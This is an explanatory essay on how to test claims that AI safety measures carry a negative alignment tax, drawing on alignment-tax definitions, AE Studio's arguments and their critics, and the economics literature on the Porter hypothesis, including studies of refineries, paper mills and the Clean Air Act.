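# How to test claims that safety measures carry a negative alignment tax

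## What does it mean to say that a safety measure has a negative alignment tax?

An alignment tax is the lost performance, or the extra money or time, that results from adding a safety measure to an AI system. Alignment means getting such a system to do what people intend without causing harm. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, counts extra developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. Some researchers and companies hold that certain measures have a negative tax, meaning that the system does better with them than without them. If this is right, companies would adopt those measures out of self-interest, without legal or moral pressure.

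Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI. Christiano was describing a possible tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. Young (2026) observes in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* that researchers use the term informally to mean that a model lost some capability, and that they measure the loss by comparing test scores before and after alignment.

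### How developers build and test a model

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions, because it only continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They usually start by training it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

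Post-training normally teaches a model to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones at the same time. To study the two separately, some developers keep a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but isn't trained to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions such a version. Developers can also add safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, which screen requests and answers and block some of them. They measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

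### Three taxes and a subtraction

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides the cost of alignment into three parts. Its figures come from Leike's work on alignment at OpenAI.

A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers, computing power and payment for human feedback. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF-trained version of its GPT-3 model, Leike gave a rough guess of 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of the post OpenAI could do it in three months by reusing data and code.

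The three parts of the tax need not have the same sign. A measure might raise a model's scores but cost millions and delay the release by a month, and calling its tax negative because of the scores would ignore the money and the delay. Adding the parts together requires a common unit. For performance, Leike suggested using the extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it is running, to match the unaligned model. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. Leike thought that even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

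Leike also used the phrase "negative performance tax" for cases in which alignment training raised benchmark scores, so the idea is nearly as old as the measurements.

Most researchers calculate the performance tax by subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = score of the pretrained model − score of the safety-trained model,

with both scores from the same general tests. A model that falls from 70 to 67 pays a tax of 3 points, and one that rises from 70 to 72 pays minus 2. The formula charges safety with everything that happened between the two scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues themselves list other contributors to the measured tax, among them the choice of training data, the settings of the training algorithm and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

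Some definitions don't allow the tax to be negative. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety training for models that reason step by step, uses the same difference but sets the tax to zero whenever the score stays the same or improves.

Young's mathematical treatment shows where the sign comes from. Suppose that a model represents safety and some capability as two directions in the space of its internal states, with an angle α between them, and that training can push the model only a limited distance B. The largest safety gain ΔS that is compatible with a capability change ΔC is then

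ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

If B = 1 and the angle is 60 degrees, the best possible safety gain is 0.87 when capability stays fixed and 1 when capability rises by 0.5. Beyond that point, further capability gains reduce the best possible safety gain, which falls to 0.5 when a developer puts the whole budget into capability. Young uses "negative tax" for the case in which a capability gain allows a larger safety gain, as it does over the first part of that range. But Young's summary figure, the tax rate, is the square of the cosine, and squaring removes the sign, so two directions that coincide get the same rate as two that are opposite. The model is also an idealisation, since it assumes that safety is a single direction.

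### The case for a negative tax

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), an early blog post along these lines, argued for a tax near zero rather than a negative one. It pointed out that buyers don't value some capabilities. Nobody today would pay more for an AI that plans billions of years ahead, so a measure that removes this ability carries almost no alignment tax.

AE Studio (2024), a company with its own alignment research programme, disputed the LessWrong entry's description of "No Tax" as the best case. *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposed a better one, in which a system is more capable "by virtue of its alignment properties". AE Studio argued that the commercial pull towards more powerful AI is too strong to resist, so even a company indifferent to safety would have a reason to use a safety technique that improves capabilities, whereas a technique with no tax only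 removes the reason to skip it. In the extreme case, AE Studio imagined a technique that eliminated the risk of human extinction and improved capabilities so clearly that no competitor could do without it.

The post offered two existing examples. One was RLHF, which began as an alignment technique and was adopted by all the leading companies because it improved their products. The other was process supervision, which rewards a model for each sound step of reasoning and not only for the right final answer. AE Studio pointed to OpenAI's o1 models as an example, though a reader objected that OpenAI had not stated in its public documentation whether o1 used process supervision. A third idea, building into AI the mechanisms that make people considerate of one another, was a conjecture.

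AE Studio's most ambitious claim was that certain techniques "shift the entire tradeoff curve". On a graph of safety against performance, the curve marks the best combinations a developer can reach with a given set of techniques. Along the curve, more safety means less performance. A new technique may move the whole curve outwards, so that the developer can have more of both. AE Studio added that trade-offs remain on the new curve. This matters more than the post allows, because a company can then choose a point on the new curve with better performance and no more safety than before.

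AE Studio also offered what it called an empirical datapoint, that the finished GPT-4 is both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model. This comparison is confounded because the two models differ in more than the safety measure. Post-training taught GPT-4 to answer questions as well as to refuse dangerous ones. Learning to answer questions could account for the whole gain in usefulness, even if learning to refuse made the model less useful.

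AE Studio's sequel, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), took the argument to policymakers in Washington. It compares alignment to solar power, which fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 and now undercuts fossil fuels in many regions. It argues that investment in alignment could have the same effect, and that government could help with grants, computing credits and preferential contracts. The fall in solar's price supports the hope that an alignment tax can shrink. A negative tax corresponds to solar becoming cheaper than fossil fuels, which a falling price does not guarantee.

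The sequel listed ten research papers as evidence but conceded that not every technique yields a negative tax. AE Studio chose papers that fitted the thesis, so the list is open to a selection effect, in which the cases shown are not a fair sample of all cases. Ten successes are weak evidence of how often safety measures have a negative tax unless the failures are counted too. Several of the papers concern accuracy in mathematics or planning, and it is doubtful that these are safety measures. Another reported a way to align a model "with minimal loss" of its earlier knowledge, in AE Studio's summary, which is a small positive tax. One reader of the sequel warned that such loose boundaries could let companies collect safety subsidies by relabelling ordinary capabilities work.

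### The replies

The first reader to reply to the 2024 post agreed that safety and capability often advance together, but held that zero is the natural lower limit of the alignment tax. The reader argued that techniques invented for alignment can also improve capabilities, but that the improvement does not depend on the safety part. If raters in RLHF rewarded helpfulness and ignored harmlessness, the model would probably be at least as capable, and perhaps more so.

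The safe systems a developer could build are a subset of all the systems it could build, so the best safe system cannot outperform the best system overall. The tax is therefore always zero or positive when measured against the best system the developer could build without requiring safety. This follows from logic, so no experiment could show otherwise.

AE Studio replied that developers can direct some techniques at either goal, while others inherently improve both. It put RLHF in the second group. This does not fully answer the objection, because the reader had just described how to run RLHF for helpfulness alone. A better defence is that companies do not know what the best possible system is. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay by a team member at Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, argues that firms optimise only among the options they know about. Safety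 work may therefore find an improvement that nobody was looking for. Economists have debated the same possibility for decades in the Porter hypothesis, the claim that strict environmental rules can make firms more competitive.

The same reader raised the issue of running time. An AI agent that checks the ethical consequences of an action before taking it will take slightly longer than one that checks only whether the action will work. The ethical check may need little extra design work, because both checks use the same machinery, but it adds time at every step, even if the agent scores higher on benchmarks.

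Another reply was that alignment work might, on average, make AI more useful, and safe advanced AI might still be much harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. Suppose that a dangerous system is five years away and a safe one eight, and that a discovery from safety research brings both forward by a year. The discovery improves capabilities, but the dangerous system still arrives three years before the safe one, and everyone has a year less to prepare. AE Studio agreed that gains from alignment research do not by themselves make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI, and said that it valued only techniques that draw developers away from building unsafe AI.

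### Two baselines

Another reader wrote that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to improve its model, spending money on alignment is a positive tax even when the alignment work also improves the model.

The same safety measure can correctly be said to have a negative or a positive alignment tax, depending on the baseline. Suppose a company spends $10 million on safety training and its model's score rises from 70 to 72. Spending the same sum on ordinary training, the best alternative, would have raised the score to 74. The tax is 70 − 72, or minus 2 points, compared with doing nothing, and 74 − 72, or plus 2 points, compared with ordinary training.

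The two baselines suit different questions. Someone who worries that safety training damages models should compare with doing nothing, and minus 2 is reassuring (though the $10 million is still a development tax). Someone who predicts that companies will adopt the training voluntarily needs the other baseline, because a company that cares only about performance would choose the option with the 74. AE Studio's claim is a prediction of this second kind. In the discussion under its post, it described techniques so useful that "even as greedy capitalists" companies would have to adopt them, and a gain over doing nothing cannot establish that.

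The choice of baseline can change the answer within a single paper. Besides the tax that never falls below zero, *SAVeR²* contains a second formula for each step of training. The method trains on safety and reasoning together, and the second formula compares the result of a joint step with the result of the reasoning part alone. To a first approximation,

tax per step = −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩,

where η is the size of the step, g_s and g_r are the directions of change that the safety data and the reasoning data call for, and the angle brackets measure how far the two agree. If they agree, this tax is negative. If they conflict, it is positive, and it can be positive at every step while the model still finishes above its starting score, because the reasoning data more than made up the loss. The first formula would then give a tax of zero. Even the second is generous to safety, since it does not hand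 the computing power that safety used back to reasoning.

### A technique, a product or a company

A claim of negative alignment tax can be about a training technique, a finished product or a whole company, and evidence for one kind of claim does not support the others.

A claim about a technique compares two models that differ only in whether the developer used that technique. The benchmarks, helpful-only versions and formulas above concern claims of this kind.

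A product includes the safeguards around the model, so it can carry an alignment tax that doesn't come from the model's weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted customers. Anthropic writes that Fable's classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests as a precaution, and a customer with such a request gets a worse product from the same model. Leike gave an older example. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses, and two rivals with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, attracted more users. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. The same caution would apply if the safer product had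 attracted more users.

At the company level, the Elicit essay defines an "alignment windfall" as an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful future AI and also to improve its bottom line within 3 to 12 months. The money could come from customers who need accurate answers, from a reputation for safety like Volvo's, or from talented people who prefer a careful employer. Benchmarks don't measure these gains, so a company could profit from a measure that lowers its model's scores if customers trust the result, and could also lose money on a measure that raises them.

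Evidence for the company claim therefore has to come from revenue, customers and recruitment, where confounds are hardest to remove. A rich company can afford both a large safety team and a better model, so the two will appear together even if neither causes the other. Selection effects are also severe. The essay estimates that perhaps 90 per cent of startups die completely, and a study of the companies still trading would miss every firm that bet on safety and failed.

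## What does the Porter hypothesis claim, and why did economists doubt it?

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed the hypothesis in 1991 in a one-page essay in *Scientific American*. He wrote that strict environmental rules "often enhance" a firm's advantage over foreign rivals and do not inevitably handicap the firm. Many of his colleagues thought the idea ridiculous, according to Pacific Standard's *Rules That Improve the Business Environment?*. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, a survey of the debate by Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2010), explains that almost all economists of the time believed a rule against pollution narrows a firm's options and therefore lowers its profits.

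Four years later, Porter and van der Linde (1995) made the full argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They said the usual view assumes a static firm, whose technology, products, production methods and customers' needs stay fixed. Such a firm has already found the cheapest way to operate, so a new rule can only raise its costs. They argued that real firms compete by innovating, which for them included changes in how a firm designs, makes, markets and supports its products. A well-designed rule could prompt innovations that would "partially or more than fully offset" the cost of complying. They called these gains innovation offsets.

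The phrase "partially or more than fully" covers both a rule that costs firms less than expected and a rule that makes them money. Much of the later argument depended on the difference between the two.

### How a rule could save a firm money

Porter and van der Linde expected offsets to be common because they saw pollution as wasted resources. A factory that discharges chemicals has paid for material it doesn't sell, and it often pays again for storage and disposal. Managers may not know how much they are losing. One large producer of organic chemicals thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497.

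Well-crafted regulation, they argued, serves six purposes:

- It alerts firms to likely waste and to possible technical improvements.
- It makes them gather information. A US law required more than 20,000 factories to report their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals, and such reporting often leads to cuts that no law has demanded.
- It makes firms more certain that investment in cleaner production will be worthwhile.
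- It puts pressure on organisations that would otherwise carry on as before.
- It stops a competitor from gaining ground by avoiding the expense while everyone else is still learning.
- It gets pollution reduced where innovation does not cover the whole cost.

With the last item Porter and van der Linde conceded that some rules cost firms money, especially in the short term.

They divided the gains into product offsets, such as better quality or a higher resale value, and process offsets, such as higher yields or less downtime. The electronics company Raytheon got both when it had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but the reusable cleaning agent they eventually adopted improved average quality and lowered operating costs.

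The chemical company Ciba-Geigy re-examined the waste water at a dye plant in New Jersey to meet new standards. It replaced iron, which left a solid sludge, with a different chemical agent, and it stopped potentially toxic product from escaping into the water. The yield rose by 40 per cent, and the company saved $740,000 a year. Porter and van der Linde do not report what the changes cost, and they note in a footnote that the plant ultimately closed. The closure doesn't prove the changes were a mistake, but a large saving on one process was not enough to keep the plant open.

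Dow Chemical used caustic soda to remove hydrochloric acid gas and left the waste water to evaporate in ponds. When federal and state rules forced it to close some of the ponds, Dow began washing the gas with water before treating it with caustic soda. This reduced the amount of caustic soda it needed and let it reuse part of the waste as a raw material elsewhere in the plant. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year, so it paid for itself in less than six weeks. That return should have been reason enough for Dow to make the change before the rules forced it to close any ponds.

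Some of the other savings depend on the baseline. At a plant that coated tablets, the manufacturer 3M spent $60,000 to replace a solvent with a water-based liquid. This saved $15,000 a year in solvent and spared the company $180,000 of pollution-control equipment. For a firm that has to comply, the switch is $120,000 cheaper than the equipment. But whether a rule makes a firm richer depends only on the comparison with a firm that is free to pollute. That firm would never have bought the equipment, so it would gain only the $15,000 a year from the switch and would take four years to recover its money.

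Porter and van der Linde also claimed that the net cost of a rule can fall as the rule gets stricter. A firm can meet a lax rule with an "end-of-pipe" device such as a filter, which adds expense and improves nothing else. A strict rule may force it to redesign the whole process, which offers more room for savings. Suppose a filter costs $1 million and saves nothing, while a redesign costs $3 million and saves $3.5 million. The lax rule then costs the firm $1 million, while the strict rule earns it $500,000. But the firm could have chosen the redesign under the lax rule, or under no rule at all. A stricter rule can therefore lower the net cost only if firms would otherwise overlook profitable changes.

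### The $10 bill on the ground

Economists argued that if a firm could cut pollution at a profit, it would have done so without a rule. They often compare such an opportunity to a $10 bill on the ground, which nobody finds because somebody else would already have picked it up.

Porter and van der Linde raised the objection themselves and called the belief that firms always choose optimally "Panglossian". They argued that firms have very incomplete information, limited attention and considerable inertia, and that what suits a manager or a department may not suit the company. They cited Green Lights, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies on saving electricity. Of the lighting projects that companies reported, nearly 80 per cent recovered their cost within two years, yet the companies had carried them out only after joining. This is good evidence that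 firms miss savings but poor evidence that they need regulation, because the companies had volunteered and the agency had only advised and cajoled them.

Two years earlier, Karen Palmer and David Simpson had taken the objection further in *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*, an article from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future. They pointed out that looking for improvements costs money, so a sensible firm stops when the expected cost of searching further exceeds the expected gain. If a rule forces the firm to search longer, it will sometimes find something valuable, but those successes alone do not show that it was wrong to stop, because the searches that found nothing also cost money. Palmer and Simpson doubted that officials could spot profitable technologies that managers had missed. They also observed that industry seldom asked for tough environmental rules,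 though it should have if such rules gave it an advantage.

Porter and van der Linde answered the objection that officials know too little by proposing rules that set goals but leave the methods to industry, reward continuous improvement and create as little uncertainty as possible. Under such a rule, the regulator only has to know where firms should look. They found it harder to answer the complaint that environmental projects crowd out better ones. They replied that firms had paid so little attention to this area that returns were probably still high, which may be true on average but false for a particular firm. The Environmental Law Institute's *Innovation, Cost and Environmental Regulation* (1999) describes a company that turned down a profitable pollution-prevention project because it required a return of 86 per cent on new investments. Another project offered that much and took all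 the available capital.

### Success stories and national totals

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied to Porter and van der Linde in the same journal issue with *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They accepted that offsets exist but considered them special cases. With hundreds of thousands of American firms under environmental regulation, they wrote, "it would be hard not to find instances" in which a rule had worked to a polluter's advantage. A collection of such instances is therefore almost no evidence about the average firm.

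Palmer and colleagues also checked with some of the companies in the success stories. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, officials at Dow and three other companies said that environmental protection was a significant net cost for their companies, despite some savings. Dow, for example, could save $2.4 million a year on one process and still lose money on environmental rules overall.

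Their national figures support the same conclusion. The United States spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, according to the Commerce Department, while the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde argued more generally that such cost figures miss innovation, because firms can easily count what they spend on a filter but not what they gain from a better process. That is a fair point, but the true offsets would have had to be more than fifty times the estimate for the country to break even.

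The broadest evidence on Porter's side was a study of 29 chemical plants by INFORM, an environmental research organisation. INFORM identified 181 activities that reduced waste at its source, only one of which had raised net costs. For the 27 activities whose return the investigators could calculate, each dollar spent had saved an average of $3.49 a year. But the study covered only projects that the plants had carried out, and managers tend to carry out projects that look profitable. The plants also cited the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation, so some of the savings may have had little to do with any rule. The Environmental Law Institute concluded that selection bias may have affected all the case studies and company programmes on Porter's side.

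Porter and van der Linde acknowledged in a footnote that no number of examples can replace a test across many industries. They added that nobody had produced an opposing set of cases in which offsets were unlikely or impossible. The lack of such cases is weak support for the hypothesis, because a firm that buys a filter and otherwise carries on as before is unlikely to become a case study.

### Three hypotheses under one name

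The two sides disagreed partly because they were not always discussing the same claim. Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), distinguished three versions of the hypothesis.

The weak version is only the claim that environmental regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation. Few economists would object to this, since a firm facing a new restriction will look for cheaper ways to comply. But a restriction cannot improve the best result available to a firm that was already maximising its profit. Jaffe and Palmer therefore inferred that, under the weak version, the extra innovation must cost the firm more than it brings in. The argument that an alignment tax cannot fall below zero has the same form.

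The narrow version holds that regulations stimulate innovation if they set a goal and leave the method open. Jaffe and Palmer doubted that this version could be tested on American environmental rules, because almost all of them at the time prescribed methods as well as goals. Porter's supporters could dismiss any unfavourable finding by saying that the rules were badly designed, but for the same reason they could not claim that those rules confirmed the narrow version.

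The strong version drops the assumption that firms find and pursue every profitable opportunity. It holds that the shock of a new rule makes managers think more broadly, and they discover products or processes that both satisfy the rule and raise profits. People have described this version as a free lunch, or even a "paid lunch".

Ambec and colleagues stress that Porter said regulation often pays for itself, not that it always does, so even the strong version is a claim about frequency. One profitable case is enough to show that offsets are possible, but few critics denied that. To show that regulation often pays for itself, researchers need a fair sample of regulated firms, which economists later tried to obtain with statistical tests.

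### Why a firm might miss a profitable change

Theorists meanwhile asked what would have to be true for the strong version to hold. Ambec and Barla (2006), in *Can Environmental Regulations be Good for Business?*, describe several models, one of which concerns managers who procrastinate. Suppose that an investment costs c today and returns V a year later. A manager who discounts next year's money by a factor δ should invest if

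c < δV.

A manager with a bias towards the present also multiplies anything that lies in the future by β, which is less than 1, and so invests today only if

c < βδV.

If a project costs 100 and returns 120, with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.8, the discounted return is 114. The project is worth doing, and the manager intends to do it next year. But the return from investing today feels like only about 91, so the manager puts the project off, and does the same the following year. A rule that compels the investment makes the firm better off by 14. Ambec and Barla note that managers who know their own weakness can bind themselves in other ways, such as by joining a certification scheme that demands continuous improvement.

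In another model, a manager knows whether a research project has produced a cleaner and more productive technology, and the owners do not. The owners have to pay the manager a bonus to get an honest report of success. A smaller bonus would be enough if the manager believed that the owners would respond to a report of failure by cutting production, and with it the manager's pay. Without regulation, the manager doesn't believe this threat, because carrying it out would hurt the owners too. A limit or tax on polluting production makes the threat credible. The bonus then shrinks, research becomes more profitable for the owners, and they invest more in it.

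Other explanations involve how firms affect one another. If a new technology becomes productive only as an industry gains experience with it, each firm has a reason to wait for its rivals to gain that experience. Firms have a similar reason to wait when they can copy the results of each other's research, which economists call spillovers. All the firms may then keep the old technology, although all would gain by switching together. A rule that forces everyone to adopt the new one can leave the whole industry richer. A minimum standard for the environmental quality of products can solve a similar problem, where no firm wants to raise quality alone.

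Ambec and Barla conclude that the strong version requires either firms that do not maximise profit or a second market failure besides pollution, such as hidden information or spillovers, which the rule must also correct. The strong version is therefore possible, but not necessarily common. Its link with the narrow version is also weaker because, as they point out, a flexible rule may not be the best way to overcome inertia. For example, a manager who procrastinates may need a deadline more than a choice of methods.

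### The same question for AI developers

For AI, the weak version would be that safety requirements lead developers to do research they would not otherwise do. For example, a company that must keep its model from giving dangerous instructions might develop a classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests. The narrow version would be that developers innovate more when a requirement sets a goal, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers, than when it prescribes a particular filter or training method. Both could be true even if every safety measure had a positive alignment tax. Only the strong version, in which the gains exceed the total loss of performance, money and time, amounts to a negative tax.

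The $10-bill question then applies to developers. If a safety measure improves a model, why does anyone need to persuade them to adopt it?

For some measures, such as RLHF, nobody does. Where a measure still needs advocates, the economists' models suggest what the obstacle might be, and each obstacle has different consequences:

- *Developers may not know about the gain.* Competitors should then adopt the measure soon after someone publishes convincing results, and advice on the model of Green Lights would be enough.
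- *The costs may come before the release and the benefits a year after it.* A manager who is judged on the release date will keep postponing the measure, even if the company as a whole would profit.
- *Rivals may be able to copy the result.* Each company would then wait for another to pay for the research, and public funding could help.
- *The measure may pay only if everyone adopts it.* A company that acts alone faces a positive tax, and the tax becomes negative only under a common rule. Companies in this position should welcome such a rule.

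The measure may still be unprofitable, or less profitable than another use of the same researchers and computing power. If well-informed developers decline to adopt a measure and also oppose a rule that would bind their rivals, that is some evidence that they do not expect to gain from the measure. Palmer and Simpson drew the same inference from the silence of American industry.

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for gains that benchmarks measure. The chemical producer overlooked more than 450 waste streams, but AI developers test their models constantly, so they are unlikely to overlook a technique that raises benchmark scores. They could more easily miss a gain that benchmarks don't measure, such as greater customer trust.

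The comparison with environmental rules is inexact in several ways. One is that Porter was writing about obligations, whereas most AI safety measures are voluntary. Companies tend to choose measures they expect to be cheap or profitable, so voluntary measures may cost less on average than those a law would impose. In this respect, companies' voluntary environmental efforts are a closer parallel.

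A training technique is also comparable to a firm's response to a regulation, such as Dow's new way of washing the gas, rather than to the regulation itself. If the technique improves a model, that shows that a profitable response exists, but not that any requirement led developers to discover it or that they would have missed it otherwise.

The idea that pollution is waste applies only partly to harmful AI outputs. A chatbot's false answer may be harmful and is also useless to the customer, so preventing it removes something like waste. A correct answer to someone who wants to build a weapon is harmful because it is useful, and blocking it recovers nothing for the company. Similarly, Richard Schmalensee, one of Porter's critics, pointed out that furnaces often produce nitrogen oxides because they burn fuel efficiently. Porter and van der Linde dismissed this as "an anomaly, not the rule".

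## What did studies of factories and firms find, and which errors did they expose?

Case studies such as Dow's could not show whether profitable rules are common, so economists turned to records that covered whole industries. They tested the weak version of the Porter hypothesis by measuring innovation, usually through research spending or patents. For the strong version, most measured total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials.

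Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, explain why a rule would normally lower productivity. A plant that must clean its smoke buys filtering equipment and hires someone to deal with compliance. These count as capital and labour, but they make none of the plant's product. If λ_L is the share of the plant's labour that still goes into the product, and λ_K the share of its capital, then

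productivity = A λ_L^α λ_K^(1−α),

where A stands for the plant's technology and α for the weight of labour in production. When compliance takes up a tenth of the labour and a tenth of the capital, productivity falls by a tenth. The plant comes out ahead only if the rule also leads it to improve its technology by more than 11 per cent.

### More research but no more patents

Jaffe and Palmer, who separated the three versions of the hypothesis, also compared pollution-control spending with research spending in 24 groups of American industries between the mid-1970s and 1991. When an industry spent 1 per cent more on pollution control, its research spending was about 0.15 per cent higher the following year. They found no significant change in patents.

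A plain comparison of industries had given the opposite result. Industries with 1 per cent more pollution-control spending did about 0.12 per cent less research. High-technology industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control, so the two kinds of spending tend to occur in different industries whatever the effect of regulation. Jaffe and Palmer removed this difference with industry fixed effects, which give each industry its own baseline. The baseline absorbs the industry's permanent characteristics, so only changes within the industry over time affect the result.

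Even then, 0.15 per cent is an average over very different industries. Research rose significantly with pollution-control spending in a third of them and fell significantly in fabricated metals. Both results held whether Jaffe and Palmer used the previous year's spending or the average of the previous five years.

The patent result is less informative than it looks because the patent office classifies inventions by technology, not by the industry that developed them. An electronic fuel-injection controller developed by a car maker counts towards the electronics industry, which blurs any link between an industry's regulation and its inventions. Ambec and colleagues report that several later studies counted only environmental patents and did find more of them under stricter regulation. Regulation may therefore have changed what firms invented without making them more inventive overall. Jaffe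 and Palmer could not tell whether the extra research was "an expensive diversion" from other projects or a sign that regulation had made firms think more creatively.

They also had no direct measure of how strict the rules were, so they used what firms spent on complying. They warned that this is a poor substitute because spending depends on the firm as well as the rule. An industry that responds clumsily spends more under the same rule, and a rule so strict that plants close can reduce recorded spending. They suggested alternatives, including government cost estimates made before a rule takes effect and the number of pages about an industry in the official register of regulations.

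### Refineries and paper mills

In *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, Berman and Bui (1998) avoided the problem by counting the rules directly. They identified 11 local air-pollution rules for oil refineries in the Los Angeles area, recorded when each took effect or became stricter, and compared the refineries there with refineries elsewhere.

Berman and Bui had several reasons to distrust reported compliance costs. The official survey asked managers for all the spending they would not have made without regulation. If a new boiler is both cleaner and more efficient than the old one, a manager can only guess how much of its price to report. Two refineries they visited had sometimes cut pollution by buying better, more expensive crude oil, without reporting the extra expense. Firms that can reduce pollution cheaply may also do so voluntarily. A study that relates productivity to pollution-control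 spending will then mix these firms with those that had no choice, and will underestimate the harm to the firms that had no choice.

Each rule cost a refinery about $3 million when it took effect and another $5 million when it became stricter. Yet the Los Angeles refineries became more productive between 1987 and 1992, a period of heavy new regulation. Their value of output per dollar of inputs, at fixed prices, rose from 1.07 to 1.10, while the American average fell from 1.14 to 1.12, a relative gain of 5 percentage points for Los Angeles.

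Ambec and colleagues list Berman and Bui's result among those more favourable to Porter, and describe the Los Angeles refineries as significantly more productive than others in the United States. Berman and Bui's own figures are less favourable. The estimated gain of 5 points has a standard error of 7, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 19. The refineries had an above-average ratio of output to cost only at the prices they themselves paid and received, apparently because they used cheap crude oil from California and Alaska. When the same prices are applied to all refineries, those in Los Angeles were less productive than the average, at 1.09 against 1.13 over the whole period.

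The comparison also depends on the years and region chosen. Between 1987 and 1992, productivity rose 7 points in California as a whole, more than in Los Angeles, although Los Angeles had the strictest rules in the state. But the 1987 records are incomplete, and between 1982 and 1992 Los Angeles did better than California. Productivity in Los Angeles rose only 1 point over that decade, and most of its gain relative to the country came from a 4-point fall in the national average.

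Berman and Bui replied to the statistical objection that their census covered almost every refinery, so the relative gain really happened. Engineers also told them that the gain was no accident, because refineries had redesigned their processes to comply with the rules, for example by generating electricity from waste gases. But a complete count can show only that productivity rose, not that the rules caused the rise, and a small group of refineries can do well for many other reasons. Berman and Bui's more modest conclusion is safer, that the amount spent on pollution control may overstate its true cost, because refineries spent heavily without any lasting loss of productivity that the study could detect.

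They also asked why refineries elsewhere had not copied the new methods if these were profitable. One possible answer is that the equipment was expensive, and refineries outside Los Angeles did not know how well it would work or which rules they would eventually face, so they benefited from waiting and letting others find out first.

*Plant vintage, technology, and environmental regulation* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2003) found a clearer loss in paper mills. Mills with higher pollution-control costs had significantly lower productivity. The loss was large in integrated mills, which make their own pulp, and negligible in the others, and it did not depend on the mill's age. Gray and Shadbegian concluded that the reported costs substantially understated the true ones, whereas Berman and Bui suspected that refineries' costs were overstated. Reported compliance spending can therefore overstate or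 understate the true cost, so a researcher cannot correct it by a fixed percentage.

### A comparison built into the Clean Air Act

Greenstone and colleagues had far more data, with nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of about 189,000 American manufacturing plants between 1972 and 1993. They also had an unusually good comparison, because under the Clean Air Act every county received a separate designation for each of four pollutants: ozone, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and particulates (fine solid or liquid particles such as soot). A county whose air exceeded the federal limit for a pollutant was in "nonattainment", and plants there that emitted a lot of that pollutant faced stricter regulation. If such a plant expanded, it had to reach the lowest achievable emission rate regardless of cost, and cuts elsewhere in the county had to offset its new emissions. In other counties, regulators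 took cost into account.

The designations allowed Greenstone and colleagues to compare a polluting plant with clean plants in the same county and with plants in the same industry elsewhere. A local recession would affect the clean plants too, and an oil crisis would affect the whole industry. In simplified form, their equation is

ln TFP = plant effect + industry and region effects + aD + bN + β(D × N) + error.

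TFP is total factor productivity. D is 1 if the plant's industry emits a lot of the pollutant and 0 otherwise, and N is 1 in years when the county is in nonattainment. β is the change in productivity that occurs only when both conditions hold. Suppose a county fails the ozone standard, and productivity then falls by 5 per cent at its polluting plants and by 2 per cent at its clean ones. β is the 3 per cent difference, assuming the 2 per cent fall reflects a local problem unrelated to the rules. If the rules also affected some of the supposedly clean plants, β understates the loss.

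The method would fail if a county's air became dirty because its polluting plants were booming, since the boom could also change their productivity. Greenstone and colleagues point out that many designations depended on the weather. Wind often carried pollution hundreds of miles, and in the 1970s the air entering the New York region frequently exceeded the ozone limit before local factories had added anything. This makes the designations somewhat like an experiment, though they weren't randomly assigned.

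The plant effect in the equation is a fixed effect, like those Jaffe and Palmer used for industries, and it gives every plant its own baseline. Suppose a well-run plant in a dirty county has a productivity of 110, a badly run plant in a clean county has 90, and regulation lowers the first to 108. The regulated plant is still 18 points ahead of the other, so comparing the two makes the rule look beneficial, while comparing the regulated plant with its own past shows the true loss of 2 points.

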